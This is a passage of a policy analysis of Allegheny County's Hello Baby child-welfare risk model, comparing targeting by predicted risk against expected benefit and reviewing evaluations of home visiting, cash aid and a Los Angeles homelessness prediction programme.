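Supporters of universal programs can answer that the complaint applies mainly to services that wait for families to come to them. Allegheny County's walk-in Family Centers served few newborns, but Family Connects contacts every family, and Rx Kids reached nearly all of Flint's mothers with a simple offer that carried no stigma.

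They can also dispute that most harm happens in the highest-risk families. *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, a commentary on mental health programmes in schools, describes the Rose hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when risk in a population follows a bell curve, a small benefit for everyone can prevent more cases than a large benefit for the few at highest risk, because most cases arise among the many people at moderate risk.

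Removals in Allegheny County don't fit that pattern well, since the top 5% of scores account for 54% of them. If every family accepted the help it was offered, then to prevent more removals than help for that group alone, universal help would have to be more than 54% as effective. But the same 5% accounted for only about 21 of the 93 violent or accidental deaths and near-deaths, so universal help would need to be only about 23% as effective to prevent more of those. The case for helping everyone is therefore much stronger for the deaths that prompted Hello Baby than for the removals its model predicts.

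Universal visits can also identify some of the families a model would be used to find. In the first Durham trial, nurses found that 44% of the families they assessed had a need that called for a local service, and 79% of the families they referred later said they had made contact with one. A county could reserve its most expensive help for families whom nurses identify this way. It would miss some of the families who refuse the visit, and these may include the families in most danger. A model can still score those families unless they opt out, but they would benefit only if they accepted help from the next stranger who contacted them.

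## Whether the families at highest risk would benefit most

Hello Baby reserves its most intensive help for the families whose newborns are most likely to enter foster care. This is a good use of that help only if it works for those families. Even if the model predicts foster care placement accurately, the program could assign a social worker to a family that no social worker could help, while a family that needed only a few months of support receives only an information bag.

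### Risk, need and benefit

Need is what a family lacks now, such as a safe home or enough food. Risk is how likely something bad is to happen if the family doesn't get the service. Benefit is the difference the service makes. The three often go together, but a mother can be very poor and in no danger of losing her child, and a child can be in great danger from a violent father whom a parenting class won't change.

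Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, express the difference in formulas. Let Y be 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Every family has two possible outcomes, Y(0) without the service and Y(1) with it. For a family with recorded characteristics x,

risk(x) = E[Y(0) | X = x]

benefit(x) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x]

where E[… | X = x] means the average over all families with those characteristics. Risk is the share of such families who would have the bad outcome without the service, and benefit is how far the service lowers that share. (Liu and colleagues subtract the other way round, because they have good outcomes in mind.)

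A family either gets the service or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same family. An agency can estimate risk from old records of families who had no service. To estimate benefit, it has to compare similar families with and without the service, ideally assigned by lottery.

Suppose a county has 50 places in a programme and two groups of families to choose from. Without help, 20% of families in the first group will have a child removed, and the programme lowers that risk by a tenth, to 18%. In the second group, the risk is 8% and the programme halves it, to 4%. Fifty families from the first group would have 10 removals without the programme and 9 with it. Fifty from the second would have 4 without it and 2 with it. Choosing families by risk alone would therefore prevent one removal instead of two, even if the risk estimates were perfect.

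Write r for a group's risk and e for the share of bad outcomes the service prevents in that group, so that the benefit is r × e. Picking the high-risk group prevents more bad outcomes when

e(low) ÷ e(high) < r(high) ÷ r(low).

In the example, the high-risk families had 2.5 times the risk, but the programme worked five times as well for the others.

Hello Baby's highest-scoring families would pass this test more easily, because its model separates risk levels so sharply. In the 2020 design, 19.9% of children with a score of 20 entered foster care by age three, compared with about 3.1% of those with scores of 15 to 19. Helping the lower-scoring families would prevent more removals per family only if it prevented more than six times as large a share of them. That could happen if the help did almost nothing for the highest-scoring families, but a moderate difference in how well it worked would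 not be enough.

The advantage of starting with the highest-scoring families is much smaller for other outcomes a programme might target. Among mothers on Medicaid, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that those in the top 5% of scores were 3.0 times as likely as the rest to use crisis mental health services and 2.1 times as likely to visit an emergency room at least four times. If help worked slightly more than twice as well for the lower-scoring mothers, a programme to reduce emergency visits would do better to start with them.

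### When ranking by risk is right

If the service prevents the same share of bad outcomes at every level of risk, then the higher a family's risk, the more it stands to benefit. The New Zealand team assumed this constant share in its cost estimates.

Choosing families by risk also works if the help is so effective that almost anybody would benefit. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of an umbrella. Someone deciding whether to carry one needs only a weather forecast, because everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain. They suggest that preventing homelessness may be similar. In Los Angeles County, two university research labs have used public records to predict who will become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer those people a sizeable sum of money. If the money nearly always keeps people housed, the programme needs only accurate predictions. The same may be true of paying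 the rent of a family who would otherwise lose a child over housing. Three years of visits from a social worker fit the comparison less well, because their effect probably depends a lot on the parent.

A county could also put the highest-risk families first on moral grounds, even if it knew that helping other families would prevent more harm. Many people believe that those with the worst prospects have the first claim on help. Liu and colleagues accept this as a reason, but want officials to argue for it openly instead of assuming that ranking by risk is also the efficient choice.

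The most common reason for choosing families by risk rather than by expected benefit is that most agencies have years of records they can use to estimate risk but have not run an experiment that would let them estimate benefit.

### Experiments that compare the two

The clearest case against ranking by risk comes from a trial with students. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York City, some of whom got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers used these results to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only some students. Starting with those least likely to apply, who seem to need a reminder most, did very badly. The best approach was to start with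 students who had a middling chance of applying, and reminding half of the students this way would have achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone.

The best rule assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same amount. Multiplying the odds by 1.3 raises a 37% chance to 43%, which matches the average effect in 2017. It raises a 50% chance to 56.5%, but a 5% chance to only 6.4%. A small push works best on people who are already close to acting. This is a concern for the text message that opens Hello Baby's offer, but less so for the help that follows, which is much more substantial than a reminder.

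An American programme for unemployed people is closer to Hello Baby in design. It scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how likely they were to use up their benefits and required those with high scores to attend training and job-search services. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Black and others, who found that people's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

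Economists have found a similar conflict in anti-poverty programmes. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used data from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya to compare giving money to the poorest households with giving it to those it would help most. They concluded that choosing households purely by poverty was unattractive unless the planner placed extreme weight on helping the poorest. In an earlier version, Haushofer (2022) also warned that planners using simpler prediction methods could reach different conclusions.

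In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of one-off grants to very poor families in India, job training, small kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, though the estimates were too uncertain to be sure. In the job-training trial, risk made no visible difference to how much people benefited. Choosing people by predicted risk tended to do somewhat better than choosing at random. Choosing by predicted benefit was clearly better than choosing by risk only in the Tennessee trial, because the others had too little data to show who benefited.

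Sharma and Wilder also simulated a much better estimate of benefit by letting the ranking draw on people's actual outcomes. Ranking by benefit then did better than ranking by risk in all five trials. In most of these comparisons, ranking by risk was the better choice only if a policymaker cared at least 4.5 times as much about a person three-quarters of the way up the risk ranking as about a person one-quarter of the way up. No agency can know outcomes in advance, though, and a ranking that uses them will favour some people who were just lucky. The simulation shows the most that better data could achieve, which may be far more than any county could get from its records.

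None of these studies concerned child protection. The nearest evidence is the first Durham trial of nurse visits, in which the whole drop in investigations came from children on Medicaid or without insurance, who were also by far the most likely to be investigated. This suggests that benefit rises with risk across the whole population, but it doesn't show whether the 5% of families at highest risk would gain more than the next 5%.

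Ranking by benefit can also be unfair. If a service works better for one racial group, the ranking will give that group more of the places. Liu and colleagues found this kind of difference in Cook County, Illinois, where electronic monitoring of defendants released before trial seemed to prevent more missed court dates among white defendants than among Black or Hispanic ones. In Durham, the nurse visits reduced emergency care more among white families than among minority families. A county that ranked families by expected benefit from such visits would tend to favour white families.

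### Learning who benefits while helping

An agency can rank people by risk and still run an experiment. One large American county puts people who need housing into priority queues according to a homelessness risk score built from public records. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes assigning people to queues partly at random. People at higher risk would still tend to go first, but the county could compare similar people who landed in different queues. The researchers tested the method with records of 2,317 people from the county's programme. They simulated the outcomes and assumed that housing helps everyone equally, so the test shows how fast a county could learn the effects of housing but not what those effects would be.

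When Allegheny County widened its top tier, it could easily have measured how much that tier's help benefits families scoring 19 by first offering the new places to a random half of them.

### Daro's review of Hello Baby

Daro questioned whether the families at highest risk would benefit most in April 2019, more than a year before Hello Baby began. The review also described advantages in using records. Prevention programmes usually interview a mother during pregnancy or after the birth, add up points for her answers and offer help if the total is above a cut-off. But yes-or-no questions give the same points to a mother who has been reported once and one who has been reported ten times. Little research supports the cut-offs, and some programmes move them depending on how many places they have.

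Other research also gives reasons to doubt the usual questionnaires. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which families at a Midwestern agency would get their children back, based on scores from two widely used assessments. Their best model based on scores alone was right in 86.4% of cases, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not go home. Random guessing would have identified 20%. The scores came from at most 221 families, so the 16.7% figure depends on very few cases.

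Daro's main criticism was that Hello Baby's records describe a family's history much more than its current circumstances. In the version Daro reviewed, only a few items from the birth certificate, such as smoking during pregnancy and plans to breastfeed, described the mother's current behaviour. No item covered her access to health care, her mental health, or whether she had friends and relatives to help, and the final model has no such items either.

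Daro noted that the gap didn't seem to make the model less accurate. The gap still matters because services can change only a family's present circumstances. A mother who was homeless three years ago but now has a steady job and a sister next door may score higher than a mother whose partner left last week, though the second mother would probably benefit more from a visit.

First-time parents, who account for about 40% of births according to Daro, are the largest group this affects. They may score low partly because they have no earlier child who could have been the subject of a report. But they can be especially responsive to help, and helping them could prevent a family's first contact with CPS. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite a review of trials in which only two programmes significantly reduced maltreatment, both focused on low-income, first-time mothers. A ranking that relies on past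 reports may miss some of the parents for whom the evidence for prevention is strongest.

Daro also worried that giving priority to the highest-scoring families could take places in home-visiting programmes from families with moderate problems, whom the programmes had served well. Families with drug addiction, homelessness, violence or serious mental illness, by contrast, often struggle to stay in voluntary programmes. Moon and colleagues make the same point about displacement in public services generally, arguing that a focus on those "most in need" can screen out people who need only brief help to get back on their feet.

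Daro notes that the county then expected 17% of the highest-scoring children to enter foster care by age five, while only about 3% to 5% of children in the control groups of intensive home visiting trials did so within seven years. Any evidence that home visiting works therefore comes from families at perhaps a quarter of the risk, and the same visits may not prevent the same share of removals among Hello Baby's highest-scoring families.

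The displacement is less serious if the county adds places. Hello Baby's navigators are extra staff, so assigning one to a family doesn't take help away from another. But part of a navigator's job is to move families to the front of the queue for childcare, housing and treatment, which pushes other families back. Daro considered none of these problems disqualifying. The review recommended that the county expand its prevention services so that any family who asked for help could get it, look into the needs of first-time parents, and track which families stayed in the programme.

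### What removal measures

So far the argument has taken for granted that the model measures risk to children correctly. But nobody can observe a child's risk of maltreatment directly, as Moon and colleagues point out, so every model in this field predicts a stand-in. Hello Baby's model predicts removal, which depends on what officials do as well as on what parents do. Roughly,

chance of removal = chance of serious danger × chance that somebody notices × chance that the agency and the court respond with removal.

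Suppose two families each have a 10% chance of putting a child in serious danger. A caseworker regularly visits the first, so somebody would notice the danger 80% of the time. Few officials see the second, so somebody would notice it 20% of the time. If half of the noticed cases end in removal, the first family's chance of removal is 4% and the second's is 1%. A model trained on removals would rate the first family as four times as likely to lose a child. A county that used this score to offer help would wrongly conclude that the first family's child is in four times as much danger.

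Removals also happen for different reasons, which call for different help. Help with rent might prevent many of the removals in which bad housing played a part, but it would do little for a baby whose parents are addicted to opioids. An outreach worker can't tell from a single score for the chance of removal which of these problems a family has.

The best defence of this target, from Vaithianathan and colleagues, is that high scores are also associated with deaths, which are not agency decisions. The association isn't limited to violent or accidental deaths and near-deaths. In their data, 13 of the 22 mothers who died were in the top 5% of scores. So were 16 of the 84 babies who died between one month and one year old, about four times as many as expected by chance.

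These numbers show that the scores reflect more than officials' habits. If anything, CPS's efforts to protect high-scoring children would make the link between scores and deaths look weaker than it is.

The check is imperfect because the team calculated these rates for all the births in its data, including those it had used to train the model. The training data left out children who died, since they could no longer be removed from home, so the model did not learn directly from those deaths. But a child who nearly dies from maltreatment is likely to enter foster care afterwards, and the model may have learned from some of those removals.

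The top 5% of scores also account for a much larger share of removals than of violent or accidental deaths and near-deaths. Some of that gap probably exists because foster care saved some children and because accidents are hard to predict. The rest would exist because the score predicts officials' decisions better than it predicts harm.

### When past help hides risk

A second flaw in the target comes from services that families had already received. Risk, as defined above, is the outcome without the service, but records show what happened to families who may have had some help. If a share p of families with certain characteristics got a service, the rate in the records is

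recorded rate = p × (risk with the service) + (1 − p) × (risk without it).

Suppose families with one set of characteristics have a 20% risk without help and a 10% risk with it, and half of them got help. Their recorded rate is 15%. Families with another set of characteristics have a 16% risk without help and got none, so their recorded rate is 16%. A model trained on these records ranks the second group higher, although the first would be at higher risk if the help stopped. The more the service reduced risk, the more likely the model is to rank families like those it helped below others.

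The hotline has the same difficulty. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a paper on whether AI language models set up risk predictions correctly, uses hotline screening as an example. A screener needs to know how likely another report is if the agency does not investigate, but for families it did investigate, the records show only what happened after the investigation. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the outcome under each decision separately, but they need data on similar families who were treated differently. Liu and colleagues add that a model fitted before a reform can keep overestimating risk after it, an error other researchers call "zombie predictions".

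This flaw affects Hello Baby less than the hotline tool. The team trained its model on children born between 2012 and 2015, years before the programme existed, so the records show roughly what happens to families without Hello Baby. But the researchers followed the children until 2018, and the hotline tool went live in August 2016. Some of the later removals came after screeners had seen a score that drew on many of the same records. Many families in the top tier are also likely to have an open child welfare case already. For those families, the recorded removal rate reflects the risk while a caseworker is involved, which might make removal more or less likely.

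### How much better prediction is worth

A county could also ask whether to spend its next dollar on a better model or on more places in its program. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo tested their theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, trying to identify the roughly 15% who would stay unemployed for more than a year. Their model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Helping the 10% of people with the longest predicted unemployment would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, and helping 25% would reach 56%. To reach three-quarters of them, the agency would have to help about 40% of all jobseekers.

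They also tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper and would let caseworkers see exactly why somebody qualified. It reduced the share of long-term unemployed people the agency would find by only 1% to 8%, which an agency could make up for by helping slightly more people.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo's finding that extra places matter more than better predictions when places are scarce applies to subsidised childcare in Allegheny County. It doesn't apply to Hello Baby's top tier if the tier's purpose is to prevent removals, because the tier has several times as many places a year as there are removals to prevent. With a better model, the programme could in principle reach many more of the children who would otherwise be removed, without adding places. But the researchers count a person as a success once the agency has found them, so their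 method can't show whether finding more of these families would keep more children at home.

The answer also depends on whom a programme most wants to reach. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash programme with survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households, a third of them below the poverty line. The government could spend its money on $100 transfers or on $13 surveys that show which households are poor. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, surveying 20% of households and paying 5% was about the right balance. When the goal gave more weight to the very poorest, the best plan was to spend much of the early budget on surveys. Hello Baby faces the same choice. A county that wants to help any struggling family needs a precise score much less than one trying to find the few children in the gravest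 danger.

The researchers also studied German jobseekers again, this time with records linked from several government sources. They grouped the information into five types and added one type at a time. A person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the gain, and the rest added little. If the same is true of Allegheny County's records, a rule based only on past contact with CPS might do nearly as well as the full model.

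Experience in education shows that good predictions aren't enough without good help. Wisconsin has scored school pupils on their risk of dropping out since 2012. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores had little or no effect on how pupils did, and that information about schools and districts would have identified struggling pupils about as well as the scores did. Georgia State University also used student data, but it built a new advising programme around the data, which raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

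## Whether scored offers reach families and improve outcomes

A high score helps a family only if a worker finds the parents and they agree to take part. Researchers from Chapin Hall and the Urban Institute have studied how often that happens in Hello Baby and how the county's babies fared afterwards. They finished an evaluation in 2025 and presented it at a social work conference in January 2026.

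### How many families take part

For *Hello Baby: Implementing and Adapting a Prevention Initiative*, Lery and Benatar (2026) interviewed 81 people with knowledge of the programme between 2020 and 2024, held focus groups with 40 parents, and used programme records to follow families from first contact. The table applies their 2023 percentages to one year's births in the county. Each percentage is a share of the row above it.

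| | Priority tier | Family Support tier |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the tier | 1,313 | 1,313 |
| Outreach staff made contact | 1,037 (79%) | 867 (66%) |
| Family enrolled | 425 (41%) | 191 (22%) |
| Family engaged further | 153 (36%) | 57 (30%) |

On this reading, about 12% of Priority families and 4% of Family Support families used services such as case management or help with basic needs. Lery and Benatar's wording could also mean that the 41% and 22% are shares of all families in each tier, which would raise the 12% and 4% to about 15% and 7%. Either way, DHS beat its goal of enrolling 30% of Priority families.

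An earlier count by Allegheny County DHS is hard to reconcile with these percentages. By June 2023, the county had identified 6,218 families for the top two tiers, and 2,355 families (38%) had enrolled. But the enrolled families include some Universal-tier parents who referred themselves, and only 325 enrolled with a Priority provider.

Reaching parents was difficult at first. The phone numbers in the data warehouse were often out of date, and Lysy describes Priority staff who couldn't decide how long to keep pursuing a mother who never answered. DHS tried a $25 gift card for parents who signed up at the hospital, but staff found offering diapers and formula worked best. Between November 2021 and May 2022, 24% of referred families enrolled. Over the next seven months, when the county moved outreach to its own dedicated teams, 37% did.

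### Investigations fell, but removals did not

*Hello Baby: Reducing Contact with Child Protective Services* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) compared children born since the launch with children born in the county before it. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and checks whether later results depart from it. *Infants, Risk, and Well-Being* (Society for Social Work and Research, 2026), the introduction to the conference session, lists the three outcomes: a baby's first investigation, first substantiated investigation and first placement in foster care, all within a year of birth.

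Investigations and substantiated investigations both fell (p < 0.0021 for each), but placements did not. The drops were probably not due to chance, but Huhr and colleagues give no effect sizes in their abstract, so it is unclear whether the drops were large enough to matter.

The researchers counted every birth, including babies whose parents turned the programme down. This avoids the common error of judging a voluntary programme only by the families who accept it. Those parents may be more organised or less frightened of officials than parents who refuse, so they might do better even if the help were useless.

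Counting every birth also makes any effect harder to see. Suppose 40% of the 210 families who engage each year would otherwise have been investigated, and the help prevented half of those investigations. That would be 42 fewer a year, a drop of about 6% for the county, since CPS investigated at least 656 of the babies born in 2021. A much larger measured drop would mean that either the lighter help given to other families also worked or something else was reducing investigations.

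The result for placements is a problem for the programme, because Allegheny County DHS chooses families by their risk of placement. DHS nevertheless lists Hello Baby first among the initiatives it credits for recent progress in reducing placements. The evaluation was unlikely to detect an effect on placements even if there was one. Families with the top 10% of scores account for between 151 and 232 of the 238 removals among a typical year's births. If 12% of those families engaged and the help prevented half of their removals, there would be 9 to 14 fewer removals, a drop of 4% to 6%. The yearly total would vary by about 15 through chance alone.

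Hello Baby may also start too late to prevent some investigations. An earlier presentation, *Hello Baby: Evaluation Strategy and Early Findings*, traced the first event after birth for 12,062 babies born in 2021. Of the 495 in the Priority tier, 177 had an investigation first, 16 entered foster care first, and 115 had contact with Hello Baby first. The programme didn't yet cover the whole county, so the balance has probably improved. But across all tiers, half of the babies whose first event was an investigation had it within two weeks of birth, while the typical first contact with Hello Baby came at four weeks.

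### Whether the programme caused the drop

Huhr and colleagues compared Allegheny County only with its own past, so anything else that changed around the launch of Hello Baby can look like an effect of the program. It launched in September 2020, six months into the pandemic, when home visits had stopped, hospital staff were overwhelmed, and many of the people who normally report families were seeing less of them.

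The national figures show how misleading that period can be. Child Welfare Monitor criticises the federal government for presenting trends that start in 2020, and argues for starting in 2019 or earlier to show the direction before the pandemic. Agencies across the country were also screening in a shrinking share of reports, so investigations could have fallen in Allegheny County without Hello Baby. The method would allow for a steady decline that began before the launch, because the decline would appear in the earlier trend. But it can't separate the programme's effect from a change that began at about the same time.

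A comparison with similar counties would help, as the 21 comparison cities did in the study of cash payments in Flint. In their earlier presentation, the evaluators planned to construct comparison groups and check that they were similar at the start, but the conference abstract describes no such groups. Huhr and colleagues defend comparing the county with itself over time as a necessary part of improving a service at this scale, and accept that a stronger causal claim would require the drop to last, "all else being equal."

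DHS expects federal cuts to Medicaid and food assistance to raise reports of neglect by 20% to 30% within a year, and eviction filings in the county are already 43% above their pre-pandemic level. If investigations rise, the evaluators will need a comparison group to tell whether Hello Baby stopped working or prevented a larger increase.

The evaluation is therefore weak evidence that Hello Baby reduced investigations, and it can't show whether the risk score contributed. Offering the same outreach and diapers to families chosen some other way might have had the same effect.

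### Trials of home visiting

Researchers have tested some of the help that Hello Baby offers, such as home visiting, more rigorously elsewhere. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Home visiting more hype than hope* (2025), 28 states had included at least one home-visiting programme in their federally funded prevention plans by April 2023.

The federal government commissioned a trial of four established home-visiting programmes, the Mother and Infant Home Visiting Program Evaluation (MIHOPE). *Beyond the Early Years* (Portilla, Faucetta and colleagues, 2025) followed up the trial when the children reached kindergarten. The trial randomly assigned 4,229 families in 12 states either to one of the programmes or to a list of other local services. When the children were about 15 months old, the home-visiting group showed small but significant improvements on four of 12 main outcomes. Mothers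 in this group provided a somewhat better home environment and were less often psychologically aggressive towards the child, and their children had fewer behaviour problems and fewer emergency visits paid for by Medicaid.

The Nurse-Family Partnership, one of the four programmes, was also tested in a separate trial in South Carolina, published in *JAMA* in 2022. The trial enrolled 5,670 first-time mothers who were eligible for Medicaid and offered nurse visits to about two-thirds of them. The first results covered births. A birth counted as a bad outcome if the baby was premature, underweight, small for the length of the pregnancy or died around birth. Bad outcomes made up 26.9% of births in the group offered visits and 26.1% in the other group, so the visits made no detectable difference. This result concerns pregnancy and is only weak evidence about whether the visits prevent abuse later.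 But the New Zealand cost estimates assumed that the large benefits found in the programme's early trials still apply, and this result is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

Both trials tested programmes that visit families for months or years. If only about 153 Priority families a year use any of Hello Baby's services, and home visiting has effects as small as MIHOPE found, the programme's visits alone are unlikely to explain a visible drop in investigations across the county.

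### Money and rent

Evidence that money reduces contact with CPS comes from people who received more or less of it for reasons unrelated to how they treated their children. In a Wisconsin experiment, some mothers on welfare kept all the child support that fathers paid, while others kept only part. Cancian, Yang and Slack reported in 2013 that mothers who could keep the full amount were about 10% less likely to have a screened-in report, although the extra money averaged only about $100 a year.

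Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and the amount varies. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian used this variation to estimate that when a family received an extra $1,000, its child was 2 percentage points (about 10%) less likely to be reported to CPS by age three.

The strongest evidence on help with rent is from the Family Options Study, a federal trial with more than 2,200 homeless families in 12 places. Twenty months after entering the trial, families offered a long-term rent subsidy were about two-fifths less likely to have recently been separated from a child than families left to the usual services. These separations include children who went to live with relatives, not only those placed in foster care.

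Most Hello Baby families can get far less help than a long-term subsidy would provide. Through the programme's partners, a family in crisis might receive a $700 stipend or one-time help of up to $2,500. The county also has housing specialists, who take referrals from Hello Baby, Family Centers and the childcare office. In the year to June 2024, they stabilised housing for 66 families, helping 39% stay in their existing homes and finding new homes for the rest.

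DHS also offers practical help to families already under investigation, and since 2023 it has done so without first opening a case. In the year to June 2025, it gave in-home support, transport or goods to 1,759 families, and 78% of them never had a case opened. DHS treats this as a sign that the help worked, but it gives no rate for similar families who got no help, and many investigations end without a case anyway.

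### Los Angeles: predicting who will lose their home

Housing is the other main field where governments use models to decide whom to help. The Homelessness Prevention Unit in Los Angeles County works much like Hello Baby. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built a model that uses records on health care, benefits, arrests and homeless services to predict who will become homeless within 18 months. County staff phone people on the high-risk list who still have homes and offer them a case manager and money for four to six months. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average household gets $6,469, which it can spend on rent, food, debts or furniture. The whole programme costs about $12,300 per household.

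The model finds people whom other prevention programmes tend to miss, such as those sleeping on a relative's sofa, who have no eviction notice to show. But staff struggled to enrol them. Between May 2022 and February 2023, they enrolled 335 (21%) of the 1,620 people they tried to contact. In September 2023 the county began building a specialised outreach team. It also cut the calls from one every three days to one a week because staff found the old schedule hard to keep up. Staff felt that the less frequent calls made the offer look less like a scam. From late February 2023 to September 2024, a period that began before the outreach team existed, 35% of people enrolled (30% of single adults and 43% of families).

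Blackwell and colleagues compared the 335 people who enrolled in the pilot with the 1,285 who didn't, adjusting for differences in their records.

| Within 18 months of referral | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | No |
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Emergency or inpatient visit | 15.2% | 16.6% | No |
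| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Jail booking | 8.1% | 13.9% | Yes |

The county's headline result, a 71% drop in the use of shelters and street outreach, comes from the second row. About 6 people used these services, instead of an expected 21. The first row shows the outcome that the model predicts and that the county's trial will use as its main test. The difference there could easily be due to chance.

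The people who enrolled also differed from the start, with more women (65% against 46%) and fewer past felony bookings. Blackwell and colleagues point out that records don't capture everything that matters. Someone being evicted, for example, may be harder to reach by phone and more likely to become homeless, which would make the programme look effective even if it did nothing. They suspect the differences in crisis care and jail bookings existed before the programme.

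They tried to get around this problem by using the fact that managers assigned people to case managers more or less at random, and some case managers enrolled many more people than others. Being assigned to a case manager whose enrolment rate was 13 percentage points higher raised a person's chance of enrolling by 12.7 points and lowered their chance of using a shelter or street outreach by 1.8 points.

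Enrolment alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large. For an extra 12.7 enrolments per 100 people to reduce the number using shelters by 1.8 per 100, enrolment would have to cut shelter use by about 14 percentage points among the extra people enrolled (1.8 ÷ 0.127). Only 4.9% of the whole sample used a shelter or street outreach. The estimate is imprecise, so the true effect may be much smaller. Case managers who are good at enrolling people may also be better at helping them, as Blackwell and colleagues acknowledge.

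Janey Rountree, who runs the California Policy Lab, told LAist that people the model flags have about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless, and that 90% of participants finish the programme still housed. The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the people flagged would have kept their homes without help, and more than a quarter of those in the pilot had some record of homelessness within 18 months. Rountree also thinks prevention will save money in the long run. If the pilot's 4.3-point difference in homelessness were real, the county would be spending about $286,000 to keep each person from becoming homeless ($12,300 ÷ 0.043). To pay for itself, prevention would have to work much better than that or greatly benefit the other participants.

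The randomised trial should give a more reliable answer. Since February 2023, the county has chosen people at random from the high-risk list to contact, while the control group receives no outreach. The county also randomly varies how much money it offers. According to County News, a single adult can receive $4,000 or $6,000, and a family's allowance starts at $6,000 or $8,000. The trial can therefore show whether an extra $2,000 makes a difference. The county expected results in 2026, but the California Policy Lab now lists the trial as ongoing, with results due in 2027. The trial needed about 1,000 enrolled participants, whom researchers must follow for 18 months.

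Even this trial could miss a modest benefit, because about 65% of the people the county contacts don't enrol, and the researchers have to count them in the group that was offered help. If 1,000 people enrol out of about 2,860 contacted, and 30% would otherwise become homeless, a standard calculation shows that the programme would have to cut homelessness among those who enrol by roughly a quarter to a third for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect, whereas the pilot's estimate was a 14% cut.

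The evidence for the money itself is better. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) cites recent research showing that temporary financial help reduces homelessness when programmes target it at households at risk. In a randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, Phillips and Sullivan found that people offered emergency financial help were 81% less likely than a control group to become homeless within six months. But those people had asked for help with an immediate crisis, whereas Los Angeles County approaches people who may have no crisis yet, or several at once. The money may do less for them, or arrive before they need it.

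### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

Allegheny County uses a second model for people who have already lost their homes. In August 2020, DHS replaced a common questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, with the Allegheny Housing Assessment to help decide who gets the county's scarce places in subsidised or supportive housing. Vaithianathan's team built it from the same data warehouse as the Hello Baby model. It estimates a person's chance of three events over the next year if they remain without housing: a jail booking, an inpatient stay for mental health care, and at least four emergency room visits. Staff get a score from 1 to 10.

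Like the questionnaires for new parents, the VI-SPDAT gave lower scores to people who hid their difficulties. The model avoids that, but it can't score people the county knows little about, so staff use a shorter survey called the Alt-AHA for them.

Here families have already come to the county for help, so the evaluation can look directly at who gets housing. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions before and after the county replaced its questionnaire with the new scores. The questionnaire had tended to give white clients higher scores than Black clients, and the county had housed white clients at a higher rate. The new scores were similar across racial groups, and staff followed them more closely than they had followed the questionnaire, but the racial gap in who got housing did not shrink.

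Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the Alt-AHA and partly to rules that favour veterans and people who have been homeless for a long time, groups in which white clients were overrepresented. They studied who received housing, not how those people fared in it. Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, co-wrote the paper.

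## Whether accepting help leads to more reports to child protection

Hello Baby's visitors are mandated reporters, and critics expect them to report some of the families they set out to help. Vaithianathan and colleagues call any such effect very small. In studies of other programmes, estimates of the increase in reports range from about 2% to about a third. The county relies on the lowest estimate, which is based on children who had already been reported.

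### How a visit can lead to a report

A home visitor who sees a bruise may call the hotline. Researchers call this direct surveillance. Surveillance is indirect when the visitor sends a mother to a clinic or childcare centre and somebody there reports her. Contact with the police seems to have a similar effect. Police make about one-fifth of the reports that child welfare agencies investigate, and Edwards (2019) found in *Family surveillance* that police file more of these reports in counties with high arrest rates.

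Visits can also lower the number of reports, most obviously by making children safer. Mejdoubi, van den Heijkant and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment*, describe another way, which they call liberal bias. A nurse may decide not to report a mother because the two are already working on the problem, or because a report would end the mother's trust. Other professionals may decide not to report a family because they know it is getting help.

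Home visits can prevent problems while making the remaining ones more likely to be reported, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose 100 mothers accept visits. Without the visits, 10 of them would have a problem serious enough to report, and 4 would be reported. If the visits cut the number of problems to 8 but raise the chance that each is reported from 40% to 50%, there are still 4 reports. An evaluator who counted only reports would see no change, although the visits had prevented two problems and exposed the remaining families to more scrutiny.

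Besides counting reports, researchers therefore check who made each one, compare investigations with substantiated findings, or see whether reports drop when the visits end.

### The study the county cites

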